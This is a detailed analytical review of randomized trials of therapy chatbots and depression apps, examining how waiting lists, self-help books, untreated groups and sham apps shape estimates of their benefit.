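People who volunteer for a trial of a new treatment may be disappointed when told to wait, and may also put off other help. If waiting leaves them worse off than people who had never heard of the trial, researchers call this a nocebo effect, the harmful counterpart of a placebo effect.

Furukawa, Noma and colleagues (2014), in *Waiting list may be a nocebo condition in psychotherapy trials*, looked for a nocebo effect of waiting lists in 49 trials of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression, with 2,730 participants. They used a network meta-analysis, which combines direct comparisons between groups with indirect ones. If therapy beats a waiting list by a wide margin in some trials and beats no treatment by a narrow margin in others, the difference between those margins gives an indirect estimate of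 how a waiting list compares with no treatment, even if no trial included both.

The odds of responding were 2.9 times as high with no treatment as on a waiting list (confidence interval 1.3 to 5.7). At that ratio, if 20% of people on a waiting list responded, about 42% of people given no treatment would. It would be surprising if promising people future help lowered their response rate that much.

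The estimate is weak, however. The difference was no longer statistically significant when Furukawa and colleagues tried to adjust for publication bias, the tendency of trials with favourable results to get published. According to a post on The Mental Elf about the analysis, only a quarter of the trials had a low risk of bias, and small trials gave systematically different results from large ones, particularly when they compared therapy with a waiting list. Unpublished failures among the small trials could produce this pattern. If the published trials exaggerate how far therapy beats a waiting list, the indirect calculation will make waiting lists look harmful even if they are harmless.

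A larger analysis found a smaller difference in the same direction. *Different control conditions can produce different effect estimates in psychotherapy trials* (Michopoulos, Furukawa and colleagues, 2021) combined 123 studies with 12,596 participants. The odds of responding were 1.93 times as high with no treatment as on a waiting list (1.30 to 2.86), which would turn a 20% response rate into about 33%. A psychological placebo, meaning sessions without the supposed active ingredients of therapy, did about as well as no treatment (odds ratio 2.03 against the waiting list).

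This strengthens the case, but it is hardly an independent replication, since Furukawa and Noma worked on both analyses, which covered much the same field. Neither analysis shows directly that waiting caused the difference, because trials with waiting lists may recruit different kinds of people, such as volunteers who badly want therapy and have been depressed for longer. Either waiting or recruitment could also explain why Whiteford and colleagues found lower remission on waiting lists than in primary care. A direct test would randomly assign people to either a waiting list or questionnaires with no promise of treatment.

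As a rough calculation, a standard conversion turns an odds ratio of 1.93 into an effect size of about 0.36, or 1.8 points on the PHQ-9 if the standard deviation is 5. If the waiting list did worse than no treatment by that amount, Therabot's advantage of 3.5 points at four weeks would shrink to about 1.7. Across the confidence interval, the remaining advantage could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.8 points.

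However, the participants on Therabot's waiting list did not seem especially discouraged. They improved by 4.22 points in eight weeks, an effect size of about 0.7 even if the standard deviation was as large as 6, whereas the waiting-list groups that Tong and colleagues pooled had an effect size of only 0.23. Therabot's participants might have improved more if they had not been promised Therabot, but given how much they did improve, a correction of the full 1.8 points seems too large, though some correction may well be right.

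### The critics, and the trials that followed

Most critics object to the comparison with a waiting list, and few dispute the numbers. Awesome Capital's *Mental Health AI Chatbot Rivals Human-Based Therapy in Less Time* (2025), a repost of a Medscape news report, quotes Paul Appelbaum, a Columbia University psychiatrist who was not involved in the trial. Appelbaum asked how Therabot would have compared with a more active control, and whether the difference came from the chatbot or from the discouragement of being put on a waiting list. He also suspected a novelty effect and pointed out that people who volunteer for a chatbot study may already find the technology appealing.

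Enthusiasts may respond better to a chatbot than the general public would, so the result may not generalise. They may also expect more from the chatbot if they get it and be more disappointed if they don't, and either reaction would widen the gap between the groups. Random assignment spreads enthusiasts evenly across the groups, but it cannot prevent these opposite reactions once participants know which group they are in.

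In a letter published by MindSite News as *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*, Linda Michaels, a psychologist who chairs the Psychotherapy Action Network, objected that Therabot's developer had run the study and that the control group did nothing. She wrote that talking about one's problems usually helps, even if only to a friend, a pet or a journal. Her objection to the control group is the more damaging one, because developers can't easily bias random assignment and the participants filled in their own questionnaires. But a developer does choose the control group, and a waiting list favoured the product more than a diary or a self-help book would have.

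Torous and Cipriani (2025) argue in *A Paradigm Shift in Progress* that almost anything is superior to a waiting list, so a trial that uses one as its control can establish feasibility but not efficacy. They ask whether chatbots are effective at therapy or whether some people benefit from talking to any chatbot. They imagine a digital placebo, a chatbot that discusses the weather, and add that even a therapy chatbot that only matched it would be impressive.

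Their verdict is a little too harsh. The trial does estimate the causal effect of being given Therabot rather than being told to wait, which is close to the practical question for someone who would otherwise get no help. It cannot show whether Therabot's training in therapy contributed anything. It also cannot support the claim by Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, that the results are comparable to "gold-standard cognitive therapy", since no participant was assigned to a therapist. Psychotherapy does beat waiting lists by a similar margin, 0.95 in the trials that Cuijpers and colleagues analysed, but that margin also includes any effects that a waiting-list comparison doesn't remove.

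Heinz and colleagues call for research with an active control and a comparison with in-person therapy of similar length. This would be the normal next step. Michopoulos and colleagues accept weak controls only in the early phases of testing a therapy, and want stronger ones in the trials meant to confirm that it works.

The next Therabot study on record has no control group. Find Trial's *Using a chatbot to help with anxiety and depression* describes a four-week study of a version called Therabot-CALM, with about 15 people who have cannabis use disorder along with depression or anxiety. Participants must score 10 or more on the PHQ-9 or a similar anxiety scale to enter, so their scores should fall even if the app does nothing. The design is reasonable for finding out whether people can use the app and what annoys them about it, but it cannot show whether the app causes any improvement in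 symptoms, which the study also sets out to measure.

In July 2026, Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* reported that several more trials in clinical settings were finishing or about to start. The article repeated the 51%, 31% and 19% figures, again without the waiting list's figures, and said that Jacobson and Heinz had founded a company, Therabot Labs, to bring the chatbot to users. A month later, Valley News reported that Therabot was still available only in research studies.

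### Flourish, an app for students who were not ill

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also used a waiting list in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*. They tested Flourish, an app whose AI chatbot, Sunnie, chats with users about their mood and suggests activities such as keeping a journal or complimenting someone. In the autumn of 2024 they randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three US institutions either to use the app at least two days a week for six weeks or to a waiting list with the usual campus support. Most of the students had no clinical disorder to recover from, and all received course or research credit, so going without the app was probably less disappointing than in the Therabot trial.

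By week six, students with the app reported more positive feelings than the control group, with an effect size of 0.33. They also did somewhat better on loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and flourishing, a broad measure that includes meaning and relationships. The app had no significant effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety, stress or confidence in academic work. Cachia and colleagues suggest that the students had too few symptoms, and used the app too lightly, for clinical measures to change.

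Without a control group, the study would have overstated the app's effect on loneliness and missed an apparent benefit for mindfulness. Loneliness fell in both groups as the term went on, presumably because students were making friends. Mindfulness barely changed among app users but declined in the control group, so the app appears to have prevented a decline among its users.

The evidence for these benefits is fairly fragile. Six of the eight main outcomes were statistically significant by the usual threshold in the analysis of change over time, with p-values between 0.020 and 0.047, but none would remain significant after a strict correction for testing eight outcomes. If the outcomes were independent, chance alone should produce far fewer than six significant results. But they were all self-ratings by the same students, and a student who liked the app or guessed what the researchers hoped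 to find could have answered all of them a little more positively.

Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that without an active control they cannot rule out such influences, including the feeling of being supported. Two of them work for the company that makes Flourish and a third advises it and holds shares, although the researchers who recruited students and collected the data had no such ties. In the app's defence, Cachia and colleagues note that 58% of users, when asked what using it had been like, spontaneously described improvements in their wellbeing. This is the same kind of evidence as the Replika users' testimony, and a student whose loneliness would have eased by November anyway could have given the same answer.

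## Therapy chatbots against a book, ChatGPT or nothing

Eight years before the Therabot trial, *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) compared a therapy chatbot with an e-book about depression in college students, instead of a waiting list. The trial lasted about two weeks and included 70 students who said they had symptoms of depression and anxiety. At random, 34 got Woebot, a mostly scripted chatbot that taught cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) in short conversations, and the other 36 got a link to the e-book.

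At the end of the study, the Woebot group averaged 11.1 on the PHQ-9 and the e-book group 13.7, after adjustment for starting scores, an effect size of 0.44. The e-book group's depression had not improved. The two groups did not differ detectably on anxiety. Among students who answered both questionnaires, anxiety fell in both groups, with an effect size of 0.37.

Fitzpatrick and colleagues interpret the fall in the e-book group's anxiety as a sign that the book was a fairly strong control, since earlier research suggests that even brief educational material can reduce distress. But the students started with average anxiety scores of 18 to 19 on the GAD-7, a questionnaire with a maximum score of 21. With scores so near the top, regression to the mean could have produced the fall in both groups.

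The e-book did not match Woebot in time or attention. Woebot sent each student a personal message every day or two, and students checked in with it 12 times on average. Nobody could track whether the control group opened the e-book, although about half of those who answered at the end left comments detailed enough to suggest they had read it at least once. The e-book described symptoms and treatments but taught no CBT. Woebot's 2.5-point advantage could therefore come from the CBT, the conversation, the regular prompts or the feeling of receiving attention.

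Dropout is another reason for doubt, because 31% of the e-book group left the study, compared with 9% of the Woebot group. If the readers who left had recovered and lost interest, the e-book would look less effective than it was. They would have had to score about 8 points lower on average than the readers who stayed to explain the whole difference. That seems unlikely, but a gap of about 4 points would still halve Woebot's advantage.

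Later trials show a similar split between depression and anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (2026), a meta-analysis, found an average benefit of 0.40 for depression across ten studies, but practically none for anxiety across eight. The depression results varied a good deal between studies, possibly in part because the control groups received different things.

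### Fido and a self-help book

*Effectiveness of a Web-based and Mobile Therapy Chatbot* (Karkosz, Szymański and colleagues, 2024) tested Fido, a Polish-language chatbot that helps users recognise and question distorted thoughts. The control group received seven chapters of *Mind Over Mood*, an established self-help book with exercises on similar skills. The 81 participants were 18 to 35 years old, had at least mild symptoms of depression or worry, and were not in treatment. The intervention lasted two weeks, with a follow-up a month later. Both groups received regular emails that asked how much time they had spent on the chatbot or book and also worked as reminders.

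| Depression scale | Group | Start | After two weeks | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | Fido | 9.97 | 7.64 | 7.22 |
| PHQ-9 | Book | 11.87 | 9.11 | 9.50 |
| CESD-R (20 questions) | Fido | 28.33 | 20.33 | 18.41 |
| CESD-R (20 questions) | Book | 30.74 | 23.03 | 23.00 |

Depression fell in both the Fido group and the book group, and the trial detected no difference between them. Anxiety and life satisfaction also improved in both. Either Fido and the book both helped, or neither did and the participants recovered naturally.

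A trial that compares only Fido and a book cannot show how much either one helps. Suppose that participants would have improved by N points in two weeks without help, that Fido adds C points and that the book adds B. The Fido group then improves by N + C and the book group by N + B. Random assignment is meant to make N the same in both groups, so subtracting one result from the other leaves C − B. If both groups improve by 2.5 points, C and B must be equal, but both could be 2.5, zero or anything in between. Both could even be negative, if participants would have recovered faster without either.

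Karkosz and colleagues acknowledge that everyone may have improved through the passing of time or regression to the mean, but they point out that depression and worry had stayed level between the screening survey and the start of the trial. In the Fido group, for example, the average CESD-R score was 27.6 at screening and 28.3 at the start. This is useful evidence against regression to the mean, which should appear mainly at the first measurement after screening if an entry cut-off caused it. It is weaker evidence against natural recovery, which can begin at any time. About half of the participants were university students recruited in May and June, so some may have finished their exams during the trial.

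In the email surveys, the Fido group reported spending an average of 79 minutes on the chatbot, while the book group reported 118 minutes of reading. Karkosz and colleagues see this as an advantage for Fido, since its users got the same effect in less time, but that follows only if both methods worked.

### The same ambiguity with 540 people

One of the strongest trials of a generative therapy chatbot against an active control also found that neither group did better than the other. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, recruited 540 US adults with raised depression or anxiety scores through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. For six weeks, 322 of them had Limbic Care, an app whose chatbot offers guided CBT exercises and open conversation. The other 218 had a digital workbook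 with the same CBT course. This comparison comes much closer than Woebot's to isolating what the AI adds.

People opened the app 9.6 times on average and spent 61 minutes on it, compared with 3.9 times and 16 minutes for the workbook. Yet depression fell by 2.67 points with the app and 2.68 with the workbook. Anxiety fell by 2.46 points with the app and 3.13 with the workbook, but the difference was not significant. The estimates are fairly precise. Multiplying the confidence interval for the weekly change by six suggests that, for depression, the app was at most 0.9 points better than the workbook and at most 0.3 points worse.

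Limbic, the company behind the app, also wrote the workbook. Its possible incentive to write a poor one can't easily explain the tie, because a poor workbook should have made the app look better.

McFadyen and colleagues accept that, without a waiting-list control group, they cannot say how much of the improvement was natural recovery or regression to the mean. In both groups, symptoms fell faster among people who spent longer on the materials. The researchers take this as a sign that the materials caused some of the improvement. But participants chose how much time to spend, and someone who is already recovering may find it easier to open a workbook. The same doubt applies to the finding that Fido's most frequent users became less lonely.

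Comparing the randomly assigned groups is a better test. The app group used its format for nearly four times as long as the workbook group but improved no more. Unless a minute with the workbook helps as much as several minutes with the app, time spent on CBT was probably not the main cause of the improvement. It is also hard to believe that 16 minutes with a workbook over six weeks lowered depression by 2.7 points. (About 10% of the workbook group printed it out, so the true time is somewhat higher.) Natural recovery, regression to the mean and the effect of answering the same questionnaire every week probably explain much of the change in both groups.

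### Adding an untreated group

A tie is easier to interpret when one group gets no intervention, because B is then zero and equal improvement means the chatbot added nothing. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* (2026) reports a tie for Wysa, an app the researchers offered to patients waiting for therapy from Britain's National Health Service. Over 12 weeks, average depression scores changed by 2.62 points with the app and 2.59 without it. However, the trial randomised only 76 patients and lost 30 of them. The difference between the groups is uncertain by roughly 3 points in either direction, so Wysa could still have helped or harmed patients considerably.

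To compare a chatbot with another activity and also measure natural recovery, researchers need at least three groups, one of them untreated. An earlier Chinese trial, *Mental Health Chatbot for Young Adults With Depressive Symptoms*, had three groups but gave each of them an activity. One used a depression chatbot, another read an e-book and daily articles, and the third talked to Xiaoai, a general chatbot for small talk. The trial matched the groups carefully by having the articles and the Xiaoai conversations follow the depression chatbot's daily themes. But if all three groups had improved equally, researchers could not have told whether the activities had helped or the participants had recovered naturally, as with Fido's result.

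*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta et al., 2026) included an untreated group. Of its 147 participants, 44 used ChatMind, a generative chatbot that follows solution-focused therapy and guides users towards small practical steps. Another 60 used ordinary ChatGPT, and 43 got nothing. The researchers asked both chatbot groups to do three sessions a week during the three-week trial, and told the ChatGPT group to talk about whatever was bothering them, as if to a therapy chatbot.

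| Outcome | ChatMind against nothing | ChatGPT against nothing | ChatMind against ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Depression and impairment (ODSIS) | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Wellbeing (WHO-5) | 0.12 | 0.20 | −0.07 |

These are effect sizes, with positive numbers favouring the chatbot named first. Only the two PHQ-9 differences from the untreated group were statistically significant. ChatMind's advantage was 2.67 points and ChatGPT's was 2.47.

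The untreated group provides an estimate of N. Its average PHQ-9 score rose by about 0.6 points, a change not statistically distinguishable from zero, while the averages in the chatbot groups fell by about 2.0 and 1.8. With only the two chatbot groups, Kuta and colleagues would have faced the same problem as the Fido researchers. The comparison with the untreated group makes natural recovery an unlikely explanation for the chatbot groups' improvement and suggests that using either chatbot was better than using neither.

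The evidence for that benefit is modest. ChatMind's result was only just significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.046), and the comparison of ChatGPT with no treatment was exploratory. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on the second depression scale. Kuta and colleagues call the untreated group "assessment-only", but everyone in the trial was to get access to ChatMind after three weeks, so this group was a waiting list. The researchers told them not to use chatbots for psychological help in the meantime.

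Expectancy could also explain the result, as in the Therabot trial, especially since the participants were enthusiastic about AI on average. A sham app would control for this better than an untreated group.

### Why "no difference" does not mean "equally good"

The three groups had an average of 49 people each. For two groups of that size, the smallest effect size that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting at the usual significance threshold is about

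2.8 × √(2/49) ≈ 0.57.

This is 3.2 points on the PHQ-9, where the participants' standard deviation was about 5.7. The confidence interval for ChatMind against ChatGPT, which also reflects missing answers and repeated measurements, implies about 3.4 points. For the study to reliably detect an advantage, ChatMind would have had to beat ChatGPT by more than either chatbot appeared to improve on receiving nothing. If ChatMind's true advantage were an effect size of 0.2, a study with 49 people per group would miss it about five times out of six, and detecting it reliably would take nearly 400 per group. Kuta and colleagues described the study as a pilot and based its minimum size on a much larger effect of 1.24.

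The confidence interval runs from ChatMind being 2.6 points better than ChatGPT to 2.2 points worse. To show that one treatment is about as good as another, researchers normally decide beforehand how large a shortfall they would accept, then check whether the interval rules out anything larger. If the limit were 1 point, Limbic's app would pass against its workbook, because it was at most about 0.3 points worse, but ChatMind would fail against ChatGPT because it could be 2.2 points worse.

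Low adherence makes the comparison harder still. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. If ChatMind helped more per session, ChatGPT's users might have made up the difference by completing more sessions. People who barely use either chatbot also pull both groups' averages towards what would have happened without one, which shrinks any difference between the groups. Among people who completed the programme, ChatGPT's users did slightly better on depression, but random assignment no longer ensured that the two groups were comparable. Only 92 of the 147 participants completed the final survey.

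### When the untreated group gets worse

A much larger trial shows that untreated people do not always improve. In *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 977 distressed Israeli students to 12 weeks of Kai (a therapy chatbot that works through messaging apps), weekly group therapy or a waiting list.

| Average score, start and 12 weeks | Kai | Group therapy | Waiting list |
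|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 7.64 → 6.72 | 8.15 → 7.88 | 7.91 → 8.90 |
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | 7.22 → 6.31 | 7.47 → 8.65 | 7.50 → 8.66 |

Kai's users improved by 0.9 points on depression, while people on the waiting list got worse by 1 point, so Kai's estimated benefit was 1.9 points. As with mindfulness in the Flourish trial, much of the apparent benefit seems to have come from preventing a decline.

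The waiting list also helps in interpreting the anxiety results. Kai's users finished 2.1 points better on anxiety than members of group therapy, who had become more anxious. Without the waiting list, the trial could not have shown whether Kai had helped or the therapy had done harm. Anxiety rose almost exactly as much on the waiting list as in the therapy group, so the therapy apparently neither helped nor did harm. Disappointment at having to wait is also a less likely cause of the rise, since the therapy group was not waiting.

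Kai's advantage over group therapy may not extend to other kinds of therapy. The therapy sessions lasted 90 minutes, and Kai's users spent an average of 82 minutes a week with the chatbot, so the total time was similar. But the therapy groups had about 20 students each, whereas Kai adapted to each student and was available whenever they felt anxious. Shoshani and colleagues acknowledge that these differences, rather than the content of the treatment, may explain part of the result.

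*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026) also reports benefits from Kai. According to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, that trial randomised 995 students and likewise compared 12 weeks of Kai with group therapy. The two papers have such similar designs and sample sizes that they may describe many of the same students, and counting them as independent confirmations would be unwise.

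Researchers without an untreated group sometimes compare their results with untreated groups from other studies. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the improvement in their trial of Limbic's app, about 2.7 points, was larger than is typical on a waiting list. But untreated groups differ too much for this comparison to be reliable. Depression rose by 0.6 points in three weeks in the ChatMind trial's untreated group and by 1 point in 12 weeks in the Kai trial's, whereas on Therabot's waiting list it fell by 2.6 points in four weeks, partly because those people had started with more severe symptoms. Limbic's app would seem to have lowered depression by 3.7 points compared with Kai's waiting list, but by almost nothing compared with Therabot's at four weeks.

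## A depression app against a sham app

In most chatbot trials so far, people knew whether they had the new treatment, so hope or disappointment could explain part of the difference between the groups. The developers of CT-152 (brand name Rejoyn), a smartphone app for depression, tried to remove this influence by giving the control group a sham app. CT-152 users do memory exercises and short lessons instead of talking to a chatbot, but the trial still gives a good idea of how much depressed people can improve while using an app that its designers did not expect to help them.

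*Evaluating the Efficacy of a Digital Therapeutic (CT-152)* (Rothman, Slomkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the two apps. CT-152 users see a series of faces. For each face, they identify the emotion and decide whether it matches the emotion shown a set number of faces earlier. The developers think this exercise strengthens the brain's control over emotion. Each session also includes a brief lesson based on CBT, and text messages reinforce the lessons. The sham app has a similar memory exercise with shapes instead of faces. Its users also receive encouraging text messages, but no lessons.

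Rothman, Slomkowski and colleagues (2025), in *A Prescription Digital Therapeutic, CT-152, for Treating Major Depressive Disorder*, report results for 386 adults. They randomly assigned 194 to CT-152 and 192 to the sham app, with three sessions a week for six weeks. All had major depression that an antidepressant had not relieved enough, and all kept taking the drug. The drug company Otsuka paid for the trial, and most of the researchers worked for Otsuka or its partner, Click Therapeutics.

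The researchers told participants that either app might work, but not that they expected CT-152 to do better. The main outcome was the MADRS, a depression scale from 0 to 60 that an interviewer completes. Interviewers phoned participants without knowing which app each one had. Both were told not to discuss the apps, because a remark about faces could have revealed which one the participant was using.

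The sham app seems to have held people's interest. Its users completed an average of 15.4 of the 18 sessions, compared with 15.1 for CT-152, and almost equal numbers dropped out of the two groups. This is only indirect evidence that the blinding worked, and the protocol's list of outcomes does not include participants' guesses about which app they had.

CT-152 took longer to use than the sham app, because the sham's shapes exercise matched only the faces exercise. *A Digital Therapeutic (CT-152) as Adjunct To Antidepressant Medication* (2026), a Psychiatric Times discussion that Otsuka sponsored, reports that CT-152 also had 18 video lessons of two to five minutes each. The lessons added 36 to 90 minutes, and users also had activities to do outside the app. If CT-152 did better, the faces, the lessons or the additional time could be responsible.

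### A result just short of significance

Clearance documents from the FDA (2024), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, give results for two sets of participants. The primary analysis covered the 354 people who completed at least one session and had MADRS scores from before and after they started. A supporting analysis covered all 386 participants.

| Scale | People analysed | Change with CT-152 | Change with sham | Difference | p-value |
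|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADRS (primary result) | 354 | −9.03 | −7.25 | 1.78 | 0.057 |
| MADRS | 386 | −8.78 | −6.66 | 2.12 | 0.021 |
| PHQ-9 | 354 | −6.68 | −5.10 | 1.58 | 0.003 |
| PHQ-9 | 386 | −6.93 | −5.15 | 1.78 | 0.001 |

The trial's primary result narrowly missed statistical significance, with a p-value of 0.0568 against a preset threshold of 0.049. The same outcome was significant when the analysis included all 386 participants.

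The result became significant in the larger sample mainly because the estimated difference grew. In the Psychiatric Times discussion, the psychiatrist John Docherty, a paid consultant to Otsuka who had helped design the study, suggests that the reason was the larger sample's greater statistical power, but that explains very little. The confidence interval is only about 1% narrower with 386 people than with 354, and if the difference had stayed at 1.78 points, the p-value would still have been about 0.053.

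The larger estimate is a weak reason to set aside the planned one, because the 32 additional people added few real measurements. At least 19 of them lacked a MADRS score that the primary analysis needed, so a statistical model had to estimate the missing scores. Analysing everyone who was randomised is still usually good practice, because it keeps the groups comparable.

The best guess is that CT-152 has a small benefit. The effect size is 0.2 if we divide 1.78 points by the standard deviation implied by the confidence interval (about 8.8), and 0.3 if we divide by the spread of starting scores. The PHQ-9 results are more favourable, but they were secondary outcomes, and Rothman and colleagues did not correct them for multiple testing. They had planned the trial to detect a difference of 3 points. If the true advantage is 1.78, the trial had only about an even chance of detecting it. Four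 weeks after the exercises ended, the difference had shrunk to 1.03 points.

People with the sham improved about 80% as much as people with CT-152. On the MADRS, 45% of sham users and 50% of CT-152 users improved by at least 8 points, which a later analysis of the trial's data identified as a meaningful improvement for a patient. In its summary in the FDA documents, Otsuka describes CT-152 users as 24% more likely to reach this threshold, but that figure compares odds. Comparing the percentages directly gives 12%, and the confidence interval includes no difference. Unless CT-152 prevented some people from improving, roughly nine in ten of the CT-152 users who improved this much would have done so with the sham.

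Among participants who started with at least moderate anxiety, CT-152 users improved by 9.01 points on the MADRS, almost exactly as much as CT-152 users overall. Those with the sham improved by only 5.39 points, so CT-152's advantage was 3.62 points, larger than among participants overall. A before-and-after study of CT-152 would not have shown that anxious people improved less with the sham. This smaller improvement could be chance, or anxious people may recover less readily without help.

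People who did more sessions with the sham also improved more. By week ten, sham users who had completed at least 12 sessions had improved by 10.8 points, compared with 9.9 for the sham group as a whole. Remembering shapes is unlikely to treat depression, so the difference probably arose because people who are already recovering complete more sessions. The same may have happened in the trials of Fido and Limbic's app.

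### Why people improved with the sham

Researchers call all the improvement in a sham group the placebo response, but only part of it, if any, is a placebo effect. To separate that effect from natural recovery and regression to the mean, the CT-152 trial would have needed a third group with no app.

Several things could have lowered depression scores in the sham group. Its members were taking an antidepressant, and staff contacted them every week. To enter the trial, they had to score at least 18 on another depression scale at two visits up to three weeks apart. Requiring a high score twice reduces regression to the mean but doesn't remove it. The researchers also took the first PHQ-9 score at the screening visit, before anyone had an app, so any improvement during the wait counts towards the change in both groups.

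As a rough comparison, the waiting-list group in the Therabot trial improved by 4.2 points on the PHQ-9 in eight weeks with no app. The sham group started at a similar level and improved by 5.1 points over six weeks plus the wait after screening. The two trials recruited different people, so the 0.9-point difference is not an estimate of the placebo effect. But a large placebo response can evidently occur with little or no placebo effect.

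*Magnitude and Moderators of Depressive Symptom Improvement in Digital Placebo Arms* (Hosono, Tsutsumi and colleagues, 2026) combined 30 trials, including the CT-152 trial, with 5,680 people. The 5,680 are apparently only the people in sham groups, since the trials averaged about 400 participants each. Depression in the sham groups improved from before to after by an effect size of 0.44 (confidence interval 0.29 to 0.59). The improvement was 0.69 in people with a diagnosed psychiatric disorder and 0.30 in people who were not patients.

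Results vary widely around these averages, which suggests that the sham group in a new trial could plausibly finish anywhere from a third of a standard deviation worse to 1.2 standard deviations better. Hosono and colleagues therefore warn researchers against assuming 0.44 when they plan a trial.

Sham groups with higher starting PHQ-9 scores improved more, with the effect size rising by about 0.05 for each additional point in a group's average starting score. Regression to the mean alone could produce this. If the correlation between first and second scores is 0.7, each additional starting point adds 0.3 points to the expected drop. Dividing that by a standard deviation of 5 or 6 points gives an extra 0.06 or 0.05 in effect size.

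The close match may be partly luck. The calculation assumes that every group regresses towards the same mean, but people with a diagnosed disorder probably regress towards a higher one, which would weaken the pattern. A placebo effect that is stronger in severe depression would also produce the pattern. Hosono and colleagues mention two possible causes: regression to the mean, and the fact that people who start with high scores have more room to improve. They acknowledge that without untreated groups they cannot separate the improvement from the natural course of depression.

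In nine of the 30 trials, only the researchers were blind, so participants could know which app they had. If the hope of having the real app caused most of the improvement, the sham groups in these trials should have improved much less. They improved by 0.47, compared with 0.54 where both participants and researchers were blind and 0.35 where only participants were. These estimates don't suggest that blinding participants makes a large difference, but they are too uncertain to settle the question, and people who knew they had the control app may still have expected it to help.

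The 0.21 difference between the 0.44 in sham groups and the 0.23 that Tong and colleagues found on waiting lists is not a reliable estimate of the placebo effect. The two sets of trials differ in severity and length, and waiting may itself make people worse. Some of the sham apps may also have helped in ways unrelated to expectation.

Sham groups improved less on anxiety. Hosono, Tsutsumi and colleagues (2025), in *Magnitude of the Digital Placebo Effect and Its Moderators*, found an average effect size of 0.28 (0.18 to 0.38) across 32 trials with 5,311 participants. Again, people with higher starting scores improved more. The paper calls all of this improvement a placebo effect, even in its title, although it measured the placebo response. The 2026 paper's title more accurately refers to improvement in placebo arms.

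### What people expect from a chatbot

Expectancy, or how much a participant expects the intervention to help, may matter more for chatbots than for memory exercises, because the same reply can seem caring or manipulative depending on what the reader believes about its source. In a 2023 experiment, Pataranutaporn and colleagues told people different things about the same chatbot's motives, which changed how they rated it. A chatbot trial that relies on users' ratings could therefore be measuring the effect of how the chatbot was advertised as well as the effect of the chatbot itself. But a change in ratings does not show that expectancy would also lower depression scores six weeks later.

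Telling people that a message comes from an AI can also change how they respond to it. Blease (2025), in *Placebo, Nocebo, and Machine Learning*, describes a study in which AI-written messages made people feel more understood than human-written ones. The benefit diminished once recipients learned that an AI was the author, and when both kinds of message were honestly labelled, recipients rated them almost identically. Users of AI companions generally know they are talking to an AI, so the results for honestly labelled messages are the better guide to their experience.

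Drug researchers can measure the effect of knowing about a treatment by giving it openly to some patients and secretly to others. Blease reports that identical treatments work significantly better when a clinician gives them openly. Patients know when they are having a conversation, so chatbot researchers have to vary what users believe about the chatbot instead. Blease acknowledges that there is still no direct evidence of how strongly digital tools produce placebo effects.

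Patients who expect more from treatment tend to improve more. *Leveraging expectation effects to improve outcomes* (Schaeuffele, Haering and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 81 samples of psychotherapy patients, totaling 12,722 people, which found a correlation of 0.18 between expectations and outcomes. It also cites an analysis which found that expectations predicted outcomes about equally well in digital and face-to-face treatment.

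A correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in outcomes, and expectations may not have caused even that much, because people can have good reasons for optimism. Someone who has come through the worst of a break-up may expect to feel better next month, and be right whether or not they get therapy. Random assignment spreads such optimists evenly between the groups. A sham can also keep the groups equally hopeful once the trial begins, if it is presented as equally helpful.

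### How a sham can fail

In *Placebos and ethics in digital therapeutics* (January 2026), Lutz and Ayearst describe two trials with opposite problems. In the first, children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) used either an app meant to improve attention or an engaging word game. The app group did better on the main outcome, but the groups did not differ on other measures of symptoms. Lutz and Ayearst think the game may have helped too, because regular, structured activity without distractions is good for ADHD. A sham that helps makes the tested app look less effective than it is.

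In the second trial, people with schizophrenia used either a treatment app or a sham app that showed little more than a timer. Afterwards, 78% of the treatment group correctly guessed which app they had, compared with 38% of the sham group. Lutz and Ayearst conclude that the sham was too bare to keep participants blind. If people in the treatment group are more confident that they have the treatment app, their expectations can make it look more effective than it is.

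If everyone had to choose one of the two apps, the 38% of the sham group who guessed correctly leave 62% who wrongly believed they had the real app. In the treatment group, 78% believed they had it, so the groups differed in this belief by 16 percentage points, not 40. If the belief lowers a depression score by 2 points, this imbalance would create a false advantage of only about 0.3 points. A comparison with a waiting list, where everyone knows their group, could include the full 2. On these assumptions, even a flawed sham removes most of the bias. The calculation does not hold if participants could also answer "don't know".

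Participants can also guess correctly because the treatment works. Those who feel better may conclude that they have the real app. In that case, a high proportion of correct guesses in the treatment group results from the benefit and does not show that the sham was flawed.

The timer may also have been too helpful for a sham, which was the problem in the other trial. Some participants used it to turn their attention away from hallucinations or to remind themselves to practise mindfulness. A sham can therefore be both too obvious and too helpful.

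Researchers can test a sham by itself to catch such problems early. Gallegos, Potter and colleagues (2025) did this in *Development of a Sham Smartphone App for Opioid Use Disorder*, with a sham they had built at the FDA's request. It looked like an app called KIOS but gave general facts about drugs instead of personalised support. Of the 20 people interviewed after four weeks, 19 believed they had been using an active treatment. Depression did not improve, with average PHQ-9 scores of 10.7 before and 11.8 after.

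This result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy to pass. The researchers had told participants that the study was about an information app and hadn't mentioned a second version, so participants had little reason to suspect a sham. Most also doubted that the app would change their drug use. They could believe it was genuine and still expect little from it, whereas a good sham has to make people expect as much benefit as the real app does. And with only 21 people and no control group, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement in depression.

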